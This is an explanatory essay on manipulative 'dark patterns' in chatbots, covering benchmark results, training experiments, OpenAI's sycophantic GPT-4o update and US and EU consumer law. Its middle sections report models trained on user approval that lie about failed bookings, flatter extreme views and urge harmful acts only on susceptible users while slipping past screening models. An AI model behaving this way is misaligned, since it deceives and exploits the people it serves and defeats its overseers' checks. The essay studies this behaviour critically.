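The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates. All three judges gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest average, and none gave any model a higher average than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge might favour models from its own company, and Kran and colleagues suspect that Gemini did so when scoring brand bias. But the Claude judge flagged the three Gemini models for brand bias even less often than the Gemini judge did, so the raw rates do not show whether the Gemini judge favoured them.

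### Prompts that invite the behaviour

Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to bring out dark patterns, so the 48 per cent figure does not estimate how often such patterns occur in ordinary conversations. Some prompts also make it hard to tell a dark pattern from a reply that does what the user asked. In one, a user says the chatbot seems friendly and asks whether they could talk every day. Llama 3 70B answered that it would be delighted to, and the paper gives this as an example of user retention. The answer is misleading, because the program cannot feel delight. But this user wanted company, whereas the users in the companion-app audit had said goodbye. A high rate of warm replies to lonely people does not show how often the same models would delay someone who wanted to leave.

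Sneaking has also changed in meaning. A shop that slips an item into the basket takes money from customers who don't notice. The paper's chatbot examples are changes to single sentences, such as replacing "obsolete" with "less relevant". The user has just typed the original and can easily compare the two versions, and it is unclear who gains from the change. It would matter more in a summary of a contract the user had not read.

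According to the paper's abstract, some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the replies cannot show this. GPT-4o flagged 64 per cent of GPT-4's answers for brand bias and 1 per cent of Mistral 7B's. That difference could have arisen without such design, because GPT-4 was a stronger model with more to recommend it, and the web pages in its training data may have contained a lot of praise for OpenAI.

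Because the test collects one reply to each prompt, it cannot detect influence that builds up over a conversation. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that such a build-up is possible. The researchers altered models to make them harmful and ran 116 conversations of 20 turns with each. The altered models' safety scores fell significantly after the second turn, while those of the unaltered model stayed high throughout. Single prompts also revealed harmful behaviour in the altered models, so a one-reply test can detect a problem but understate how bad it gets. Switching off randomness also makes the test miss replies that users see only occasionally.

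Shi and colleagues also object that DarkBench lacks a formal definition of a dark pattern in a language model and provides no evidence about whether people notice the patterns or how they interpret them. The benchmark does not measure whether anyone changes their mind, either. A high score would not show that they do, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not consistently predict how well it succeeds.

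### The effect of one category

Harmful generation is hardly a dark pattern, and it belongs in the test less than any other category. When a user asks for an essay praising starvation diets and the chatbot writes it, the chatbot has not steered her into a choice she would not otherwise make. The essay may still hurt her or its readers, and a developer has good reason to prevent it. GPT-4o, which served as the judge, agreed with people most closely on this category, with a kappa of 0.96.

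Each model's overall score is the plain average of its six category scores, which makes the effect of this category easy to calculate. In the order anthropomorphisation, brand bias, harmful generation, sneaking, sycophancy and user retention, the scores of the two highest-rated models are:

GPT-3.5 Turbo: (0.66 + 0.31 + 0.85 + 0.62 + 0.26 + 0.95) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.61

Llama 3 70B: (0.60 + 0.26 + 0.68 + 0.90 + 0.24 + 0.97) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.61

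Without harmful generation, the tie disappears:

GPT-3.5 Turbo: (0.66 + 0.31 + 0.62 + 0.26 + 0.95) ÷ 5 = 0.56

Llama 3 70B: (0.60 + 0.26 + 0.90 + 0.24 + 0.97) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.59

GPT-3.5 Turbo shared first place largely because it complied with dangerous requests more often. Excluding that category moves Gemini 1.5 Flash further, from seventh place to second, because it refused most such requests but scored high on sneaking and user retention. The average over all models barely changes, from 48 to 47 per cent. The new gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B is small enough to be due to chance, so it does not prove that Llama is more manipulative. The change in order still matters to anyone choosing a model by its rank, because compliance with dangerous requests is not a measure of manipulation.

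### A larger successor

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, ten categories and nearly 40 models, the newest from 2025. Three LLM judges decided each label by majority vote, which avoids relying on GPT-4o alone. One new category, asymmetry abuse, applies when users admit they don't know something and the model exploits this to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. Another, substantive evasion, covers changing the subject to avoid a difficult question. Two more apply only to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One covers presenting the reasoning in a way that makes an answer look more authoritative than it is, and the other covers reasoning that relies on fallacies or selective evidence.

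The average rate was 28.2 per cent in Chinese and 28.9 per cent in English. These rates are lower than DarkBench's average, but they do not show that models improved, because the two tests differ in several ways. Liu and colleagues used different prompts, categories and judges, and they excluded replies in which a model refused to answer for safety reasons. Llama 3 70B took both tests and scored 61 per cent on DarkBench and 30 per cent on Liu and colleagues' test in English. Its rate of anthropomorphisation fell from 60 per cent to zero. Meta released that model for anyone to download, and a downloaded copy does not change, so the most likely explanation for its lower scores is the difference between the tests.

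Comparisons within DarkBench+ are more reliable. Claude Opus 4, in its reasoning mode, had the lowest rates of dark patterns, 18 per cent in Chinese and 12 per cent in English. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, had the highest, 37 per cent in Chinese and 44 per cent in English. User retention was the most common pattern, at over 70 per cent in both languages. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, and a reasoning mode did not reliably lower the rates.

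### Training on simulated approval

A benchmark measures how a finished model behaves, but not why. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for a cause by training models themselves. They tested what happens when a developer rewards a model for pleasing its users, as the camping shop did with its star ratings, without telling it to manipulate anyone.

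The experiments started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model replied to users played by a second language model, which gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training adjusted the model towards the approved replies, and the next round started from the updated model. The conversations covered four situations: users with personal problems talking to a chatbot as they would to a therapist, users booking travel, users deciding whether to try something harmful such as smoking, and users asking about politics.

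Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model came to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user had said they wanted it. In the political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views. In the travel conversations, the booking software always failed, but users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The trained model often told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned the trip instead, for example asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

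At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore reran the therapy conversations with a small minority of susceptible users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice. The same effect appeared when the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

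This makes the behaviour hard to detect with standard prompts. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, an auditor who sampled 149 users at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But most benchmark prompts contain no information about the user, so adding more of them would not help. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. When only 2 per cent of the users in training were susceptible, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

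Two remedies largely failed. The first mixed ordinary safety training into each round, up to three quarters of the data. This improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The second used GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and discard harmful ones before training, which often helped. In the travel conversations, screening stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the screening model to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, screening removed much of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline replies that had passed.

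Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a plan to deceive them for their own benefit. Definitions of manipulation often require evidence of intent, but the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent from this reasoning because it may not reflect what produced the model's answers.

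The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they admit that the conversations about smoking and similar decisions unrealistically assume that people who take the harmful advice have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad advice. Larger models, up to Gemma 2 27B, also became more harmful under the same training. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer exchanges make the problem worse.

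### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on approval from real users. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began to restore the previous version on Monday. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that, as well as flattering people, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

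In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which until then had limited sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of earlier chats may also have worsened the sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

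OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a random group of users and compare it with the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, according to four employees, one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If the press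 reports are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning. OpenAI, however, states that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with advice people soon regret but might not with flattery they keep enjoying.

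### A/B testing and training on feedback

A/B testing of web pages can leave a company with a trick that nobody planned. For example, a designer at a film service may move the cancellation link on the account page below the viewing history only to make room for a larger picture. If that version loses fewer subscribers, the service may keep it.

Training on feedback differs from testing versions of the account page mainly in where the alternatives come from. A person usually designed each version of the page, even if nobody understood why one of them won. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the alternatives came from random variation in the model's replies, so a phrase could win without any employee ever having seen it.

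Training can also fit its results to individual users much more closely. Suppose a manipulative phrase wins approval from an extra 50 in every 100 susceptible users but loses it from 5 in every 100 of the others, and that 2 per cent of users are susceptible. Among 10,000 users, 200 are susceptible and 9,800 are not. If everyone sees the phrase, the net effect on approval is:

(200 × 0.50) − (9,800 × 0.05) = 100 − 490 = −390

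An ordinary A/B test would lead a company to reject the phrase because it annoys too many people. But a model that uses it only with the 200 gains 100 approvals and loses none. Here, relying on the average result protects the susceptible minority when everyone sees the same web page. That protection disappears once the system can tell users apart. Companies can also show different web pages to different visitors, but someone has to decide how to divide the visitors. Williams and colleagues gave their model no rule for dividing users, and it learned the distinction from the feedback.

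A/B testing and training on feedback also leave different evidence. After an A/B test, an investigator can compare both pages and see, for example, that a link has moved. Training on feedback changes a model's numerical parameters, and the investigator has to talk to the model to find out how its behavior has changed and for which users.

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings, then evaluated it with an A/B test that relied largely on users' ratings and usage patterns. The test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it measured the same thing that the training had rewarded.

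### Rewards for persuasion

A company might also train a model directly to persuade. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studies models that compete for sales, votes or attention from simulated audiences, and attributes misaligned behaviour to that competition. Its measure of misalignment is open to dispute because it includes populist language in political messages, though the paper concedes that populism can reflect real public feeling. The use of simulated audiences is a weaker objection here than it was for Williams and colleagues. If people start sending AI agents to shop for them, a sales model trained on simulated customers will meet the kind of customer it was trained on.

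In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for how much they changed a listener's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially because the reward did not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing beliefs. Some of the facts the models invented were deceptive, while others were ordinary hallucinations, which the reward did nothing to discourage.

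The same researchers had more success with remedies than Williams and colleagues. They told the model which strategies to use, started from a stronger model and changed the reward to also take account of how the model persuaded. Together, these measures made even small models better behaved and more persuasive. This is encouraging for companies that sell things, because it suggests that honesty need not reduce sales, but it is less reassuring for anyone worried about persuasive power itself. The reward also depends on recognising bad tactics reliably. A language model doing this may flag harmless replies, as GPT-4o did in DarkBench, or miss a bad tactic, such as a remark about the weather in New York.

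## Enforcement cases and laws

To win a case, a regulator has to prove each element of a specific rule, usually about particular customers and screens. A high score on DarkBench would therefore not show that a developer had broken any law. Recent cases show what evidence has been enough, and how much of it would exist if the customer had been talking to a chatbot.

### The Federal Trade Commission's tests

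The United States has no general federal statute against dark patterns, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on an old law against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires the FTC to prove intent.

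In September 2022 the agency's staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report that applied these tests to interface design but created no new duties. It sorted designs into those that induce false beliefs, those that hide or delay important information, those that lead to unauthorised charges and those that undermine privacy choices. It also advised that companies comparing versions of a page should measure whether customers understand the terms, as well as how many buy. Following this advice, a film service that kept a new account page because fewer people cancelled would also check whether subscribers could still find the cancellation link.

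### Epic Games

In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay \$520 million to settle two FTC cases. Of this, \$275 million was a penalty for breaking children's privacy rules, and \$245 million was for refunds to players who had paid for things they did not mean to buy.

According to the agency's complaint, players could buy an item with a single button press, and the buttons worked inconsistently from screen to screen. Players bought costumes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, or by pressing the button next to the preview button. Epic also locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies.

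The FTC argued that it was unfair for Epic to charge people without their consent. The charges were the injury, and players could not reasonably avoid them because of how the buttons were laid out. Anyone with a controller could have reproduced the accidental purchase. The agency also had more than a million user complaints and warnings from Epic's own employees, which suggested that the problem was widespread and that the company knew about it.

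The agency made the order final in March 2023 and had sent players nearly \$200 million by mid-2025. Because Epic settled, no court ruled on whether its buttons were unlawful.

### Amazon Prime

The case over Amazon's Prime subscription came closer to a judgment. The FTC sued in June 2023, partly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which is more specific than the general law. It requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the important terms before taking customers' billing details, get their informed consent before charging them, and give them a simple way to stop the charges.

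The complaint alleged that Amazon had fallen short on all three. Customers saw repeated offers of Prime at checkout, and the option to buy without it was harder to find. To cancel, they had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon called this process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The agency quoted internal messages in which one employee called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". Amazon simplified the process shortly before the agency sued.

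On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 act by taking billing details before it disclosed the terms of Prime. He needed little more than the order of the screens to reach that finding. The internal documents mattered more for the penalty. A company can violate the act without knowing it, but the FTC can obtain civil penalties under the act only if the company knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that it was breaking the law.

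Amazon settled on 25 September, during the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a \$1 billion penalty and \$1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about \$43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel, and to pay for an independent supervisor to check that it was complying.

### The "click to cancel" rule

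The FTC had meanwhile adopted a general rule for subscriptions in October 2024, which would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. Industry groups challenged it, and a federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, less than a week before most of it was due to take effect. The court found that the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which was required because the rule would affect the economy by more than \$100 million a year. The judges did not decide whether the requirement on companies was reasonable.

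The 2024 rule has no force, and the FTC began work on a replacement in early 2026, starting again from the first stage of rulemaking. The 2010 act and state laws still apply, and the Amazon settlement came eleven weeks after the court's decision. But the agency lost a fixed standard, so it has to argue in each case that a particular cancellation process is not "simple".

### Article 25 and the blue checkmark

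Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act expressly bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article covers only platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A chatbot that talks privately to one customer does not obviously fit that definition. The article also excludes practices that the EU's consumer and data-protection laws already cover, which leaves rather little for it to ban.

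On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the Digital Services Act. Of this, €45 million was for the blue checkmark, and the rest was for failings in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. The checkmark once meant that the company had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. Under Elon Musk, X began selling it to any subscriber while still calling those accounts verified. The Commission concluded that X did not meaningfully check who was behind them and that users could no longer judge whether an account was genuine.

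The act does not require platforms to verify users, so the Commission faulted X for claiming that it had. The Commission could prove this by comparing the on-screen wording with X's actual procedure for granting the badge. It had also examined internal documents and interviewed experts. In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, so no court has yet upheld the Commission's reading of Article 25.

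A case against Meta is less advanced. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their forms for reporting illegal content, including unnecessary steps that could discourage people from reporting it. Meta can respond to the finding, which is not a ruling that it broke the law.

DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) criticises the act because its rules on dark patterns give consumers no concrete rights they can use against a platform. Someone swindled by a fake "verified" account gets nothing from the fine.

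### Misleading people without meaning to

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is more useful to European shoppers because it covers every trader. It prohibits false information that is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a careful trader could break this rule. An Austrian travel agency had advertised in its brochure that certain hotels were available only through it on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in writing but broke their promise, so the claim was false through no fault of the agency. In *CHS Tour Services*, the court held that a practice that meets the test for misleading consumers is unfair, whether or not the trader met the standard of professional care.

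The judgment applies readily to chatbots. The camping shop that never read its logs is in much the same position as the travel agency. Its chatbot's claim about the stock was false and likely to hurry an average shopper into buying. The shop could not defend itself by arguing that no employee wrote the claim.

In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot in November 2022 about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this, pointing out that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C\$650 in damages, plus interest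 and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, and Air Canada had not explained why its web page should be more trustworthy than its chatbot.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Without it, he would have had to prove what a program had told him in a conversation nobody else had seen. (The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.)

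### The AI Act and significant harm

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation by AI systems directly. Article 5 has prohibited certain practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To show that a system breaks the ban on manipulation, an authority has to establish several things in turn:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
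- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too requires significant harm.

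According to the act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm, and the words "or the effect" support this reading, although "purposefully" seems to require intent. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission goes further and accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human feedback, which is how the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to lie about flight bookings.

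The harm requirement excludes much more. Ruth lost at most £30. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, Jessie's most effective goodbye kept people about 80 seconds longer than a neutral one. Neither is a significant harm to anyone, although an authority could try to add up small losses across a group. The preamble also mentions harm that accumulates over time, which might cover a companion chatbot that slowly draws a man away from his friends. But the authority would need evidence from months of conversations and would have to show that he would otherwise have kept his friends. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the act was not written with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

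### American laws on companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, among others, so it does not cover Ruth's camping adviser. Operators must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind any user they know is a minor to take a break. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines also use. The final law mainly covers disclosure and safety, so a companion that begs an adult not to leave may well comply with it.

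The law's main strength is that people who have suffered an injury can sue for at least \$1,000 per violation. They need not wait for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

Washington's HB 2225, enacted in March 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to what the chatbot catalogues cover. When users are minors, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a companion to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Examples include praising the user excessively to foster attachment, encouraging a child to withdraw from family and friends, asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them, and simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to end the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues had counted almost exactly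 the last of these in companion apps, though their simulated users were not minors.

The "reasonable measures" standard changes what a plaintiff has to prove. A single guilt-tripping reply does not by itself break the law, since the operator may have tried hard to prevent it. But an operator that never tested how its companion responds when a user says goodbye would have a weak defense. Washington enforces the law through its general consumer protection act, which lets individuals sue only for injury to their business or property. A father could sue over what his daughter spent on the app, but recovering damages for her loneliness would be harder.

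Regulators can also penalize a companion app without proving that it manipulated anyone. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, and according to Mills, the decision cited the app's age checks. Missing age verification is easier to prove than manipulation, because an investigator can test for it by trying to sign up.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they earn money from engagement and how they develop and approve their characters. The agency used its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Such an inquiry need not lead to a case, but it lets the agency demand information that outside auditors cannot get, such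 as what a company measured before it released a character.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which it presents on its page *Digital Fairness Act*. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states can still change any of it. If adopted, the act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

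The proposal would repeal the 2005 directive and move most of its content into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls enforcement the more important reason for the change, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. In the largest cross-border cases, it could then investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

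**Dark patterns.** Article 10 would ban traders from designing, organising or operating their websites and apps in ways that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface.

An annex adds ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that an authority would not need to show that a listed pattern is liable to influence anyone. The list includes presenting a refusal to buy as the wrong choice, which covers the button about the microwave dinner. It includes persistently asking people to reconsider a decision, which could cover the chatbot that questions the man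 with the vegetable box. It also includes false or persistent claims that a product is scarce or popular. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) gives the example of "only two seats left at this price".

Suppose the camping shop really has two tents left, but its chatbot would have told every customer that regardless of stock. Rules against false statements do not cover that message. A ban on "persistent" claims of scarcity might, but that would depend on the final wording and the courts. It is also uncertain whether a sentence that a model composes in a conversation is part of how a trader "operates" an interface, though the verb is broad enough to make this plausible.

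Article 17 would apply to products that are designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can foreseeably do so. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), adults would have the right to turn off four kinds of feature: content that plays on without regular breaks, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for engaging at set times or more often, and features that simulate personal relations. The last kind includes persistent prompts to keep talking to an automated system, and the preamble mentions AI companions and general chatbots.

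Autoplay is code that a company can disable. A companion chatbot's pleas for the user to stay a little longer may be learned behavior, with no specific code to turn off. The company would then have to instruct the model not to plead, filter its replies or retrain it, and test whether the pleading had stopped. It would also have to decide how much of the simulated relationship an off switch should remove. Users may not have the option of an affectionate companion that doesn't plead with them to stay.

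The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would treat minors differently from adults. Roeingh reports that providers of companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general chatbots. Key4biz's *Compagni AI* summarises the combination as a design duty for minors and a switch for adults. It warns that a fourteen-year-old whom the age check mistakes for an adult would get the switch instead.

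**Agents that buy things.** Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. At first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, based on criteria such as a maximum price, or none. She could change this choice at any time.

The most demanding rule would require an agent with a conflict of interest to disclose it and get the user's confirmation before buying, whatever the user had chosen earlier. Suppose Marta lets an agent buy coffee for up to €15 without asking her, and one roaster pays the agent's provider €1 each time the agent proposes its coffee. The agent would have to tell Marta about the payment and get her confirmation before ordering that coffee, but it could order from a roaster that pays nothing without asking her. The law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) compares this to the duty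 of loyalty that a human agent owes the person they act for. The rule would make advertising an awkward source of revenue for such agents, since every paid proposal would interrupt the customer.

The rule would expose hidden payments for recommendations, but it has gaps. A shop's own assistant always has an interest in the sale, so William Fry doubts whether the assistant could buy from the shop's catalogue without asking. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports a similar doubt about commissions that a merchant pays only after a sale, which may not count as payment for "proposing" a contract. Article 10 protects consumers from manipulation but does not mention merchants that manipulate the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. If Marta's agent misreads her request, national law would decide who pays for the coffee.

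### Vagueness, burden and the replies

Companies have objected to such laws in both the United States and Europe. Amazon argued that the 2010 act did not give it fair notice of what counted as a "simple" way to cancel, but the judge let the case go ahead. In Europe, trade associations such as CCIA Europe argued before the proposal appeared that authorities should first enforce existing rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) cited in support a letter from 20 member state governments to the president of the European Council, asking the EU to cut red tape.

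The complaint about vagueness has some merit for the general ban in Article 10. Philosophers do not agree on what "manipulate" means, and a company cannot tell from the word alone whether its chatbot may mention that an offer ends on Friday. The complaint is stronger for emotional dependency. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test in advance for a harm that may take months to emerge. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog adds that 12 months is a short time to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

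A list of prohibited patterns gives companies something to check their products against. Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, asked for clear, practical rules partly so that businesses would know what the law allows. But chatbots can pressure people in ways that nobody has listed, so the Commission would be able to add patterns without new legislation. This would help the law keep up but make it less predictable for companies, and the blog predicts a dispute over whether such a power belongs to the legislature.

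Consumer groups answer concerns about the burden by pointing to what people already lose. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (March 2026), from the federation of European consumer organisations, BEUC, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The Commission expects its proposal to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. Some of that saving would be income that companies now earn from unwanted subscriptions, which helps explain why the two sides weigh the costs differently.

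Others think the proposal requires too little. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak called it a "historic mistake" to offer adults only an opt-out from addictive design. A Key4biz article makes the same case for companions, because a switch helps only users who know it exists, can find it and decide to use it against a product designed to keep them using it. The article proposes that simulated intimacy be off until the user turns it on. Research on dark patterns shows that default settings influence people, so the choice between an opt-out and an opt-in in Article 17 could matter more than the wording of the ban in Article 10.

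### The legal tests compared

| Law | What an authority or claimant has to show | Does intent matter? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | The practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. | No | In force |
| FTC Act, unfairness | It causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and benefits do not outweigh. | No | In force |
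| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | The seller failed to disclose terms, get consent or offer simple cancellation. | Knowledge matters for penalties | In force |
| EU directive of 2005, misleading actions | False or deceptive information is likely to change the average consumer's decision. | No | In force; the Commission proposes to replace it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A platform's interface deceives, manipulates or materially impairs free and informed decisions. | No | In force; X is contesting its fine |
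| AI Act, Article 5, manipulation | A manipulative technique distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. | The effect is enough | In force |
| Washington's HB 2225 | The operator did not take reasonable measures to keep listed techniques from minors. | Possibly, where a technique must be "designed to" have an effect | Applies from January 2027 |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | An interface is likely to deceive or manipulate, or uses a listed pattern. | No | Proposal |

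Most of these laws would not require Ruth's lawyer to prove that the camping shop or its chatbot intended to manipulate her, although researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be intentional. Under consumer law, the lawyer would need the message, the stock figure and an argument that the message was likely to hurry an average shopper. Under the AI Act, she would also have to show significant harm, which Ruth did not suffer. The general rules on misleading customers are therefore more useful than the AI Act against everyday commercial manipulation by chatbots.

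A court that considered only the average consumer would miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which reserved its harmful advice for susceptible users. European law lets courts consider the average member of a vulnerable group instead. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal keeps this option where the trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability, including vulnerability due to personal circumstances. That might cover the recently bereaved, but it is less clear that it would cover a group that only the model has learned to recognise, unless the company should have tested for it.

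### Proving what the chatbot told people

The FTC could show a jury printouts of Amazon's cancellation pages, since every customer who took that route had seen much the same ones. Moffatt's screenshot was enough for his claim against Air Canada because he had to prove only one conversation. A regulator that wants to fine a company for what its chatbot tells customers in general needs to know how often the chatbot says it.

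Suppose an authority sends testers to have 40 conversations with the camping shop's chatbot, and 12 of them hear a false claim about stock. That is 30 per cent, but with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. If 500,000 customers used the chatbot that year, between about 90,000 and 227,000 of them heard a false claim. Even the lower figure is enough to show a misleading practice, but the estimate is a poor basis for refunds because it does not identify which customers are owed one. The shop could also reply that it updated the model in June, so tests in September do not show how the chatbot behaved in the spring.

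Article 34 of the proposed Offline and Digital Fairness Act would let courts and authorities order a trader to disclose how an online practice is designed and operates. They could also demand information about its impact on consumers' behaviour, according to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026). National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* reports that the Commission could make test purchases and require explanations of algorithms during inspections. An explanation may be less useful for a chatbot than for a checkout page, because the company's engineers may not know why the model generates a claim such as "there are two tents left". Logs of the chatbot's messages to customers, and records of how the company tested and rewarded the model, would be better evidence.

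If a trader fails to produce the requested evidence, that failure may count against it, though trade secrets would keep some protection. But chat logs are personal data, and companies often have good reasons to delete them after a few weeks. If the shop has deleted its logs by the time Ruth complains, a court would have to decide whether the deletion was good privacy practice or a way to avoid producing evidence.
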